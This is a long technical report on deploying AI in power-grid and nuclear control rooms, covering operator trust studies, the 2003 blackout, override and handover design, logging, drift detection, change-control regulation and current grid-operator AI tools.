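*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study with one participant at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a realistic replica of a grid control room. In seven scenarios on a simulated grid with 118 buses, he had to prevent the overloads or voltage problems that would follow the loss of a particular line or transformer. He worked with and without advice from an early-stage neural-network tool, and was free to ignore the advice.

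He took longer with the AI in four scenarios, by between 19% and 96%, and less time in the other three. One of those three is weak evidence because he solved it from memory. He saw each scenario at least twice, so practice complicates the comparison, but it can't explain all the differences. In one scenario he took almost twice as long with the AI, even though he had already solved it without the AI. In another he took half as long with the AI, even though he used it on his first attempt. A statistical test found no significant effect of the AI on his times.

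In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted the AI less than the written procedures on every measure, with average ratings of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for the AI and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. One practical reason was that the tool identified places on the grid by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. Another was that it often proposed load shedding (deliberately cutting off customers). Operators treat this as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without shedding load.

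His mistrust did not always match the tool's performance. In the scenario where he took almost twice as long, his solution with the AI changed the grid only about half as much as his solution without it, and both solved the problem. In another, he found a complete solution with the AI on a test console, then left out one step on the main console because he was confident he didn't need it, and some equipment stayed outside its limits. He had diagnosed the problem correctly, but a final check of the effect of his action would have shown that it wasn't enough.

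A single participant can't show how operators in general would behave, and this one had only a day of training on an unfamiliar grid and unfamiliar procedures. He also worked alone, without the team a real control room has. Wenskovitch and colleagues intended the study mainly to test a method and give the tool's developers early feedback, and it did both well. Substation names are easy to add, but a developer who never watched an operator use the tool might not have thought of them.

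### August 2003: authority without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint US-Canadian task force's final report, published in 2004, traced the start to Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy did not know that their control room alarms had failed.

The alarm software, which did not use AI, stalled soon after 2:14 p.m. The operators' screens still showed the grid but no new alarms, just as they would if nothing were wrong. When the main server failed at 2:41, a backup took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the servers but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computer system had failed.

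Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. People at other utilities and power stations phoned to report trouble, but the operators saw no matching alarms and did not realize how serious it was. At 4:06 another major line disconnected, and the failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop. The task force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the blackout.

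The operators had the authority to shed load and an hour to do it, more than twice the 25 minutes in the pump example. They did not shed load because they had not noticed the problem. An AI that monitors a grid could fail in the same way, and if operators had stopped checking the readings themselves, the lack of warnings would reassure them.

### What the control room needs

Operators need at least one way to notice trouble without relying on the AI or the computer that runs it. They also need to know when their alarms have stopped working. For example, the alarm system could send a test signal every minute to a separate device that sounds a buzzer if two signals in a row fail to arrive. A device like this would have gone off in FirstEnergy's control room within minutes of the alarms failing.

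CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that AI may need new features that show how uncertain its output is, and alarms for questionable performance. These could shorten diagnosis, but only if the uncertainty figures are accurate. About nine in ten recommendations marked as 90% certain should be right, and the owner has to check that they are. An AI can also display high certainty when it is wrong, particularly in conditions unlike its training data, so the displayed figure doesn't replace the separate instruments.

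The stop control has to work when the AI's software has frozen, so it can't be a button on the AI's own screen. Something else also has to take over when the AI is stopped, as with the safe halt that EU law will require. In the pump example, this means opening the valve.

Operators have to practise every step of an override, including noticing and diagnosing the failure. A drill that begins with the instructor announcing that the AI has failed leaves out those two steps, which take 14 of the 25 minutes. The NRC wants crews to repeat full demonstrations of complex actions periodically, partly to check that routes are still clear and equipment is still in place. The three regulators add that training may need to teach people how to recognise an AI failure, and that it has to be updated if the AI changes.

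The person who takes over from the AI must be free of other duties. The NRC does not let plants count members of the fire brigade among the staff available for manual actions, because during a fire they would have to do both jobs. An owner who reduces the crew because the AI has lightened the work should check that the remaining staff could handle the worst hour, when the AI has failed and the plant also needs attention.

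Operators also need clear authority to refuse. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that an unclear division of responsibilities can cause hesitation or conflicting actions at critical moments. The cost of a false alarm matters too. Suppose a stop costs $10,000 and the damage it might prevent would cost $10 million. Stopping the AI is worthwhile whenever the chance of that damage is above one in 1,000, so nearly all justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards. If a manager demands an explanation for each one, operators will wait until they are more certain.

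Some reactors may change their output automatically to follow demand on the grid. Under the US rules that the NRC describes, there must be a way to immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation. A licensed operator can do this, but so can an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with stricter settings than the ones the safety analysis relies on.

### Handing control over and back

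If an AI gives up control without warning, the operator has to start working out what is happening and how to respond at the worst moment. A better handover starts early and shows the operator why the AI is giving up control, what it last did, which limits are closest and how much time is left. The display should also show clearly who is in control. Morrow and Hughes Green list mode confusion, or misunderstanding what state a system is in, among the errors that digital control rooms can introduce.

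Bainbridge's operators took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, and even a good display can't make that instant. A fallback controller can provide the time. If it can hold the plant steady for an hour, the pump's operator has 90 minutes instead of 30, which is ample for the 25-minute override. The operator can start following the process closely half an hour before a planned handover, such as one for maintenance on the AI.

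CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also ask when and how control can return to the AI after a person has taken over. The conditions for an automatic return, such as a stable plant well inside its limits, are not enough, because the operator may have stepped in for a reason the monitor can't detect. One named person should decide, after learning what caused the problem and whether the AI's readings match the independent instruments. The AI can then spend a few hours in advisory use, while operators compare its proposals with what they would have done.

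Whoever restarts the system should also ask the people who use it whether it works. FirstEnergy's technicians finished restarting their server at 3:08, almost an hour before the blackout spread beyond control. If they had called the control room then, they might have learned that the alarms were still not working.

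## Records, retraining and change control

After an operator has switched off an AI, someone has to find out what went wrong before the AI can safely resume control. Suppose an AI that sets the steam flow to a distillation column asks for 30% more steam at 14:03, and the operator takes over a minute later. An investigator would need these records to reconstruct the decision:

| Record | What it could reveal |
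|---|---|
| Inputs, with the times of measurement and arrival | The AI acted on a false or outdated reading |
| Versions of the model, its settings and its training data | The training data contained nothing like that afternoon's conditions |
| Output, before and after any limit changed it | The AI asked for 60% more, and a limit cut the request to 30% |
| Uncertainty, if the AI calculates it | The AI was unusually uncertain, but no alarm sounded |
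| Limits and alarm settings in force | Someone had widened a limit that morning |
| The operator's display and response | The operator saw the request 40 seconds late |
| What the plant did next | The extra steam would have been harmless, or even correct |

The systems that produce these records need synchronized clocks. If the control system's clock is two seconds behind the AI's, the valve can appear in the log to open before the AI requested it. On the grid, a fast protective relay can act in about 33 milliseconds, so even a 50-millisecond clock error can make an effect appear to precede its cause.

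Storage is rarely an obstacle. A year of the chiller AI's inputs and outputs, for example, would take up about 50 megabytes. Security takes more thought, because CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use a central store of operating data to plan more precise attacks. The AI itself should be able to add to the log but not edit it.

### Why the AI's own explanation is not enough

A language model can write a fluent explanation of its decision, but that explanation is another output of the system under investigation, so investigators need other records to test it. Suppose the AI's explanation is that it added steam because the column was cooling, but the log shows that the temperature reading had stopped updating six minutes earlier. With the same model version and inputs, an investigator can rerun the decision, substitute the true temperature and see whether the AI would still add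 steam.

A language model's decision is harder to reproduce. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different answers. The log therefore needs to include the complete original output and the settings that control the randomness.

The agencies still encourage operators to ask for explanations, which can help them check a recommendation. But the agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation tools, which mainly help developers, are good enough for operational technology.

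### Two kinds of drift

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two kinds of drift that can make a frozen model less accurate. In data drift, the original data no longer represent what the model receives in service. In model drift, the model no longer faithfully represents what it is supposed to model.

Suppose an AI forecasts a region's peak electricity demand from the weather. A summer hotter than any in its training data is data drift. A new data centre that adds 100 megawatts (MW) of demand in all weather causes model drift, because the inputs look the same as before but the forecasts are now too low. CISA and its partners use "model drift" more broadly, to include unfamiliar inputs, so a contract needs to define the term.

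Software can detect data drift as soon as unusual inputs arrive, but to detect model drift it has to compare forecasts with actual demand. One common method is a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up errors that might look harmless individually. Each day, the software takes the error e, which is actual demand minus the forecast, and updates a running total S:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + e − k)

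It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops ordinary errors from building up, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. Suppose the errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 MW. With k = 50 MW and h = 400 MW, the first eight days after the data centre opens might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
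| Error (MW) | 120 | −30 | 160 | 90 | 210 | 40 | 150 | 130 |
| Running total (MW) | 70 | 0 | 110 | 150 | 310 | 300 | 400 | 480 |

The alarm sounds on day 8, although no single error was much more than twice the standard deviation. A threshold of 300 MW would have triggered it on day 5, but would also cause more false alarms. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the averages are:

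| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a 100 MW shift | Delay in detecting a 50 MW shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 118 days | 6 days | 17 days |
| 400 MW | 336 days | 8 days | 27 days |
| 500 MW | 930 days | 10 days | 38 days |

CISA and its partners advise owners to compare the number of false positives with the number of true positives. If real drift occurs about once every two years, about two-thirds of the alarms at a 400 MW threshold are false, compared with under half at 500 MW. The higher threshold takes only two days longer to detect the data centre. For a forecast, that delay seems worth accepting to reduce false alarms, but it could be too long for a process in which the extra days of errors would damage equipment.

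Real forecast errors aren't independent, because one hot spell can push them in the same direction for a week. False alarms will therefore be more common than the table suggests. The test also can't detect a fault before it causes errors, so if a model fails only in ice storms, the test will miss the fault until the next ice storm.

### An update from trigger to rollback

When the alarm sounds, engineers first need to find out why the errors have grown. If a thermometer has begun to read 3 °C low, retraining would teach the model to compensate, and the forecasts would go wrong again once someone replaced the thermometer. The chiller AI's daily retraining compensated for sensor drift in this way. That was reasonable for air conditioning, but in a hazardous process it could hide a fault that needs repair.

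In this case the cause is the data centre, so retraining makes sense. The engineers check the new data for errors from faulty meters and signs of tampering, and make sure it still includes rare conditions. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that retraining can introduce new biases or cause overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

Regression tests then check whether the new version can still do what the old one could. An overall average is a poor test, as these invented results for one year show:

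| Average size of error | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 345 ordinary days | 110 MW | 80 MW |
| 20 heatwave days | 150 MW | 400 MW |
| Whole year | 112 MW | 98 MW |

A retrained model can have a lower average error than the version it replaces but make much larger errors during heatwaves, when the grid may have little spare capacity. Engineers can avoid approving such a model by setting a separate pass mark for each kind of rare event before they see the test results. If the records contain too few examples of an event, engineers can add simulated ones.

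CISA and its partners recommend testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and then in production. Before the production tests, someone who did not train the new version should review the results and have the authority to reject it. The approval should cover an exact set of files, so that even a small correction afterwards requires another review.

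The new version then runs in shadow mode, producing forecasts while the old version's remain in use. A month of this may reveal a mislabelled input or a slow response, but it tests the new version only in that month's weather. Shadow running is less informative for closed-loop use, because the plant responds to the old version's actions and the test doesn't show how it would respond to the new version's.

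A limited release comes next. The grid operator might use the new forecasts in one district, and a factory might install a new controller on one production line with tighter limits than usual. Releasing a version to one site at a time prevents a hidden error from reaching every site on the same day.

Before the release, the team should decide what would make it return to the old model, such as two forecast errors above 300 MW in a week. To switch back, it needs the old model and the software, settings and data formats that model used, and it should practise the switch. The old model would still underestimate demand by 100 MW, so staff would have to add that amount by hand. In a chemical plant, restoring the old software would not undo changes the new version had already made to the contents of a vessel.

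### What learning in service leaves out

An adaptive system that updates itself every night can't go through this process. If shadow running takes a month, each version would be about 30 updates behind by the time it finished. Automatic tests can run overnight, but an independent reviewer can't study a new version every morning, and a limited release would last only until the next night's update. Rollback is also harder, because if a fault built up gradually, the team may not know which of the last 30 versions was still good.

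An owner can keep much of the benefit of learning by letting a copy of the model learn in shadow mode, freezing it at intervals of, say, three months, and putting each frozen version through the full change-control process. CISA and its partners recommend continuously updating models with new data and validating them in simulation before deployment.

### The change rules an update would meet

Hazardous plants already have procedures for controlling change, though these were written mainly for pumps, valves and conventional software. Four sets of US or North American rules show how well these procedures suit AI.

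| Rule | What it covers | Main requirement | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Changes to a reactor or its procedures as described in its safety analysis report | Evaluate the change and seek a licence amendment if it meets any of eight criteria | Nobody can measure how likely the new version is to fail |
| Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 | Quality of a reactor's safety-related equipment | Control design changes as strictly as the original design | It does not explicitly address software quality |
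| CIP-010 | Important computer systems on the grid | Authorise and check changes | It concerns security, not the quality of a model's output |
| Process safety management | Processes with large amounts of hazardous chemicals | Review changes before making them | It exempts "replacement in kind" |

The US rule 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the owner of a nuclear plant make some changes without the NRC's approval. The owner needs a licence amendment if a change requires new technical specifications, which are part of the licence, or meets any of eight criteria. Four of these cover more than minimal increases in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two cover new types of accident and malfunctions with new results. The other two cover the limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material and the methods used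 in the safety analysis.

If a reactor's owner retrains a frozen model that controls the water supply to the steam generators, the owner has to show that the new version is hardly more likely to cause a malfunction and that it can't cause one with a new result. Both are hard to show when nobody can list every way a neural network might fail. Fixed output limits help because the owner can then analyse the worst output the limits allow.

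The rule covers procedures and the operator response times they assume, so it can also apply to an AI system that only advises operators. If operators using a new version took six minutes longer to diagnose a fault, the owner might need an amendment.

The rule requires the owner to keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, which can be decades later. It does not specify whether those records should include a working copy of each model version.

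Appendix B, which dates from 1970, requires someone other than the original designer to check a design, and applies equivalent controls to later changes. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would add an optional alternative, Appendix T, with explicit software requirements. It would be available only for plants that closely follow an earlier design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, points out that these requirements would not apply to digital controls that are not formally safety-related but still matter for defence in depth. Owners may well want to use AI in those controls.

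The grid's standard, CIP-010, is also changing. Version 4 relies on a recorded baseline of each system's configuration. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved version 5 in March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Version 5 takes effect on 1 July 2028, the first day of the first quarter that is at least 24 months after the order's effective date of 26 May 2026. Dragos, a security company, gives the same date in its briefing *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April, which does not fit that rule. Utilities may adopt version 5 early, beginning six months after the order took effect.

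NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires utilities to authorise changes that alter how a cyber security control behaves, and to verify that the control still works. For the most important systems, they must also test such changes beforehand and check for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days. A retrained forecasting model could pass all these checks even if its forecasts got worse, because the checks cover things such as network access, passwords and malware protection.

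The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule requires chemical plants to have a written procedure for managing changes. Before making a change, the plant must consider its technical basis and its effect on safety, decide who can authorise it, and train the people it affects. The rule exempts replacements in kind, which are parts that meet the same specification, such as an identical pump. A retrained network may have the same inputs, outputs and file size as the old one, but it behaves differently, so exempting it would be a mistake. If retrained networks are not exempted, this rule suits AI best of the four, because it covers any change that affects the process. It leaves the choice of tests to the plant.

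A new use needs a review even if the model has not changed. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI that uses cameras to detect fires in an auxiliary building. Moving it to a room with safety equipment could expose it to conditions that were not in its training data.

### Approving changes in advance

If every retraining requires a long review, owners may put off updates and keep using models that have drifted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to avoid this with medical devices by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not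 count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the initial assessment.

The NRC's July proposal takes a similar approach to the computer models used in safety analysis, but not to software that controls a plant. An owner could change these models without prior approval if the NRC had approved the owner's programme for checking them and measuring their uncertainty. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards says this would apply to models of low or medium risk. It supports the proposal overall but notes that developers of advanced reactors may struggle to use this part because they have little operating experience. Public comments are due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

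The proposal would also let owners use calculated risk to show that a change to the plant has only a minimal effect. According to the advisory committee, each change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage. Weekly updates that each added 4 × 10⁻⁷ would all meet this limit, but together they would add about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in a year. The proposal therefore limits the cumulative risk to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. This route would be hard to use for AI, because the calculation requires a failure probability.

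Pre-approval could work for an AI that controls a hazardous plant, but only if the plan defines the permitted changes narrowly, for example as retraining the same network on new data from the same sensors. A new sensor, a wider output limit or a new task would need a fresh review.

The tests would have to be good enough to catch a bad version, which is harder for a plant than for many medical devices. A developer can test an AI that reads medical scans on thousands of patients with known diagnoses, but a plant may have records of only a few emergencies. The owner must also not keep retraining until a version passes. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, there is about an even chance that at least one of 14 will pass. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require a record of the failures.

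Small losses in accuracy can add up. If each of ten updates increases the error by 2%, the last version's error is 22% larger than the original's. The owner should compare every new version with the one the regulator originally approved, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

The most important condition is that independent protection can contain the worst output of any version the plan allows. A bad update might then waste energy or shut the plant down, but it should not cause an accident. Pre-approval seems reasonable for an AI that has this protection and sends setpoints within fixed limits. An AI inside the protection system may have no further safeguard against its errors, so each version should have its own review.

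### Models that change without notice

Change control works only if the owner knows that something has changed. A vendor can replace a model in its cloud service overnight without changing the product's name. If the vendor also retires the old version, the owner can't go back to it.

CISA and its partners advise owners to negotiate for details of a product's AI features and where its models run. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. CISA and its partners do not specifically mention advance notice of new versions, but owners should also ask for it, and for the right to keep the old version until they finish their own tests.

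The grid standards help only a little. CIP-010-5 requires utilities to verify the source and integrity of software before installing it, if the supplier provides a way to do so, but a utility that uses a cloud model may install nothing. The 35-day checks also have an exception for equipment that can't support them, such as a sealed "black box" device. FERC was concerned that utilities could apply this exception without oversight and ordered NERC to set criteria and require reports. In a separate order, FERC (2025) gave NERC 18 months to propose standards that address gaps in how utilities manage supply chain risks.

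An owner can look for unannounced changes by sending the model the same 200 test cases every night and comparing the answers with stored ones. A conventional frozen model should normally give the same answers each time. With a language model, perhaps four answers differ on a typical night. If the differences are independent, 12 or more would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 nights, so the owner would have good reason to call the vendor. But by then the new version may have been in use for hours. If a model can act on equipment, the owner should run a copy that the vendor can't change remotely.

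## Power grid control rooms

Operators in a grid control room keep frequency, voltage and the loading of each line within limits. Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage varies by location and depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors without doing useful work. If equipment in an area absorbs too much reactive power, the voltage drops. If it absorbs too little, the voltage rises, and generators may disconnect to prevent damage. Operators limit line loading because current heats a line and makes it expand and sag, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

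Operators also have to prepare for possible failures. Under a rule known as N−1, the grid must be able to lose any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, and stay within its limits. Software checks this by simulating the loss of each element in turn. A grid with 10,000 elements needs 10,000 simulations each time its state changes. Checking every pair of losses would take about 50 million simulations, which is one reason the rule normally covers only single losses.

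### A switching action that fails the rule

Suppose three identical lines, A, B and C, bring 600 megawatts (MW) to a city, so each carries 200 MW. Lines B and C can carry 400 MW each, but damaged equipment limits line A to 180 MW. An AI proposes disconnecting line A to end the overload. The other two lines would then carry 300 MW each, which is within their limits.

| Action | Line A (limit 180 MW) | Line B (limit 400 MW) | Line C (limit 400 MW) | If line B then fails |
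|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 200 | 200 | A and C carry 300 each, so A is 120 over |
| Disconnect A | 0 | 300 | 300 | C carries 600 and is 200 over |
| Disconnect A and start 200 MW of generation in the city | 0 | 200 | 200 | C carries 400, exactly its limit |
| Keep A and start 240 MW of generation in the city | 120 | 120 | 120 | A and C carry 180 each, exactly A's limit |

The AI's proposal violates the N−1 rule. If line B failed, line C would be 50% over its limit and would probably disconnect too, leaving the city without power. A display that showed only present flows would not show the operator this risk.

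But the operator's best response is to accept the switching action, which disconnects line A, and also add a local generator. With A disconnected, 200 MW of local generation is enough to satisfy the rule for the lines, compared with 240 MW if A stays in service. The rule also covers the loss of a generator. If a single generator supplies the extra power and then fails, the lines have to carry 600 MW again. B and C can carry that without A, but if A is still in service, it is overloaded again. To find the best response, the operator needs a tool that shows what would happen after each possible loss.

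### Who has authority to act

In November 2024, NERC published a non-binding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It presents AI as a way to improve forecasts and support operators, who still make the decisions. The risks it discusses include poor data, outputs that nobody can explain, cyberattacks and overreliance on the tools.

NERC's mandatory standards don't specifically address AI, but they specify who is in charge. PER-003 requires control rooms to use NERC-certified operators. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or issuing "Operating Instructions" to others. IRO-001 gives a similar duty to reliability coordinators, who oversee larger regions. A company that receives an instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

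NERC defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, which excludes discussions of options. An AI's recommendation therefore seems to be only an option until an operator turns it into a command. The definition doesn't rule out closed-loop use, in which the AI adjusts equipment directly, because conventional software already adjusts generators automatically. But the company remains responsible for the result.

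TOP-001 also gives operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and assessment tools. If an AI tool is one of these tools, engineers need the control room's approval before they take it offline for an update.

Giving an AI agent its own login would also raise the question of how to apply CIP-004, a security standard that requires background checks and training for people with access to the grid's most important computer systems. A post on Energy Central, an industry website, argues against changing the standard to let AI agents qualify as if they were cleared staff, on the grounds that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure that a fixed problem won't return in a slightly different form. This is a good reason not to let language models control circuit breakers, but it applies less to a small neural network with frozen weights,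 a narrow task and fixed output limits.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity industry and expected standards to fall behind adoption (*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, 2025). The main federal action since then concerns AI's use of electricity. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other computational loads (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC and the grid operator PJM each sent FERC proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

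These rules matter to control rooms even though they don't cover control-room software. *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a voluntary NERC guideline from May. NERC has seen large customers cut their demand or make it oscillate within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

### What grid operators use now

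ERCOT, which manages about 90% of electricity demand in Texas, reported in August 2025 that it was using two machine-learning systems. One forecasts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts demand from large customers that can adjust their use. Both update their forecasts every hour for the next two hours, the next day and the next week. They average the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds forecasts for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but most of the seven are variations on decision trees, so they may make the same errors in unusual conditions.

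Staff view these forecasts in an analysis tool. ERCOT's dispatch software, which uses conventional optimisation rather than AI, sends generators new targets about every five minutes without a person approving each one. If an AI tool's forecasts went straight into that software, they would change the output of power stations, so the tool's owner would need to assess it as more than a forecasting tool.

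ERCOT traced most anomalies in its real-time market prices to wrong inputs to the dispatch software, and found that some issues could go undetected for over six months. It is developing an AI tool to find such errors faster.

In a white paper, ERCOT lists language models that recommend emergency actions, such as load shedding, among possible future uses. It also warns that these models are probabilistic, which limits their reliability in critical applications. Emergency advice seems the weakest idea on the list, because a hasty mistake could cut off power to thousands of customers.

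PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM was not talking about autonomous operation and that the operator's discretion was "more important than ever". PJM already uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review applications to connect new power stations, for example by checking whether applicants have shown that they control the site. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with MIT on AI for similar connection planning. Both uses come long before a control room has to deal with the new power station.

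PJM has tried several AI projects closer to operations and dropped some for reasons other than accuracy. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids. It did exceptionally well for some of those grids, but PJM dropped it because no staff were assigned to maintain it. PJM also ended a project whose model could show changes in demand as a storm crossed an area, because no one could tell from the results what to do.

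PJM's usual tools and procedures are designed mainly for one possible failure that would overload one piece of equipment. After a storm in 2022, PJM faced 16 transmission outages, 10 further possible failures to guard against and several limits at risk. It told the utility American Electric Power to cut off customers in advance to prevent a cascade.

PJM's researchers later developed a way to calculate how much load to shed in such a case, using machine learning to suggest which local power lines to disconnect. Tests went well, but Walter and colleagues report that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM issued it. An operator could realistically do this with minutes to study the plan and a display that shows what would happen after each of the ten failures.

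European grid operators also use AI mainly for forecasts and advice. Britain's operator, NESO, has used solar forecasts that the non-profit Open Climate Fix produces from satellite images. TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of Germany's, has developed GridOptions, a tool that suggests switching actions for the next day, and TenneT's operators decide which to use.

Most new applications in 2026 fit the same pattern. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found utilities using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Unauditable outputs and uneven results were holding back wider use, and one expert said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support operators in real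 time. None of these operators has reported letting a learning system switch transmission lines by itself.

### Reinforcement learning on simulated grids

Researchers have tested closed-loop switching mostly in simulation, using reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. At each step, the AI receives the state of the grid, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. Training aims to maximise the total reward:

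r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a blackout 100 steps later (just over eight hours) counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

One common task is topology control, which means changing how lines connect at substations. Suppose a substation has six connections, and operators can attach each to either of two metal conductors called busbars. That gives 32 different layouts. A grid with 36 such substations has about 10⁵⁴ layouts, far too many to test one by one. A trained neural network can suggest a promising one in a fraction of a second. Switching also costs almost nothing, whereas starting another generator uses fuel.

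What the AI learns depends heavily on the reward. In the three-line example, suppose the reward subtracts one point for each megawatt of present overload. Doing nothing scores −20 and disconnecting line A scores 0, so the AI learns to disconnect the line. If the reward instead subtracts a point for each megawatt of the worst overload after any single loss, doing nothing scores −120 and disconnecting the line scores −200. With the second reward, the AI learns the N−1 rule, but the software has to simulate every possible loss at every training step.

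In 2019, RTE, the French transmission operator, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants trained AI systems to keep a simulated grid running in five-minute steps. The first competition used a grid with 14 substations, and later ones used grids with up to 118. In one 2020 contest, an opponent disconnected lines without warning. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks of that year's main competition, but its AI did not keep the grid running in every test scenario.

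Many of the best entries did nothing while all lines were well within their limits. When a line came close to its limit, they simulated several candidate actions and chose the best one. Part of their success therefore came from a conventional simulator that checked the neural network's suggestions, much like the filters used to contain AI in other systems.

A 2021 competition required the AI to warn a human operator when it predicted that it would lose control of the grid. The competition limited the number of warnings, because an AI that warned constantly would be useless. Control rooms need an AI that can give such warnings, although the competition simulated the operator as well as the grid.

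The competitions' simulator calculates steady power flows at five-minute intervals, so it leaves out what happens between them. An AI trained on it could learn to manage the grid through a hot afternoon, but it would learn nothing about collapses that take seconds.

More recent results are better but still rest on small tests. Malik's two-level AI with a safety filter completed all 20 simulated episodes without failing, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as about 14%, or one in seven.

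### Learning for emergencies

Emergency control is a separate task that takes seconds or less. After a short circuit, the motors in air conditioners can stall and draw so much current that voltage stays low. A conventional relay disconnects a preset group of customers if voltage remains below a threshold for a set time. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Huang and colleagues trained an AI in simulation to choose when and where to disconnect customers, aiming to restore voltage while cutting off fewer of them.

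No operator could approve each of these actions. Stewart and colleagues write that high-consequence uses such as autonomous protection may need to be designed with a fallback and conditions for manual control. Manual control comes too late for a stalled motor, so the fallback has to be automatic. The ordinary relay could stay in service and act whenever voltage remained low for too long, whatever the AI did. The relay would not stop the AI from cutting off too many customers, so the AI would also need a fixed cap on how much load it could shed.

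### Assistants that use language models

During a major disturbance, operators may receive more alarms than they can read. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 to study how AI could help with problems such as data overload. Language models have since become a popular way to build assistants, because operators can ask them questions in ordinary words.

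EPRI (2026) has developed one called aLLarMa, which anyone can try on a demonstration site. For example, if an operator asks for all voltage alarms at a substation, the software returns a diagram of the equipment, a table of matching alarms and a written explanation from a language model. It keeps operational data separate from the model and can run on a utility's own server without an internet connection.

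EPRI says in its slides that guardrails built into the design "eliminate hallucinations", but gives no error rate. Keeping the data separate should prevent the model from inventing alarms in the table. The model could still misinterpret the question and, for example, search the wrong substation. The table would then be accurate but wouldn't answer the operator's question, so the software needs to show which equipment and period it searched.

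The error rate matters because operators could ask many questions. If the operators in a control room ask 200 a day and 1% of the answers are wrong, they get two wrong answers a day. Answering 300 representative test questions without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Missed alarms need a separate count, because an operator may notice an irrelevant alarm in a list but can't tell from the list that an alarm is missing.

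In 2026, EPRI added basic suggested actions to aLLarMa, turning it from a monitoring tool into an advisory one. Testing now has to cover whether each action would work and whether the grid could still withstand the loss of any one element afterwards. A language model can't establish that by itself. In 2024, researchers at the US laboratory NREL proposed an assistant called eGridGPT, which would simulate a suggested action before showing it to the operator.

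EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, is for engineers who study the grid in advance. It proposes a scope of work for the engineer to approve, then creates AI agents to run the simulations and write the report. EPRI is also trying it on relays that have operated wrongly, with a pass or fail result for each element. Engineers have hours or days to check these results, so errors are easier to catch than in the control room.

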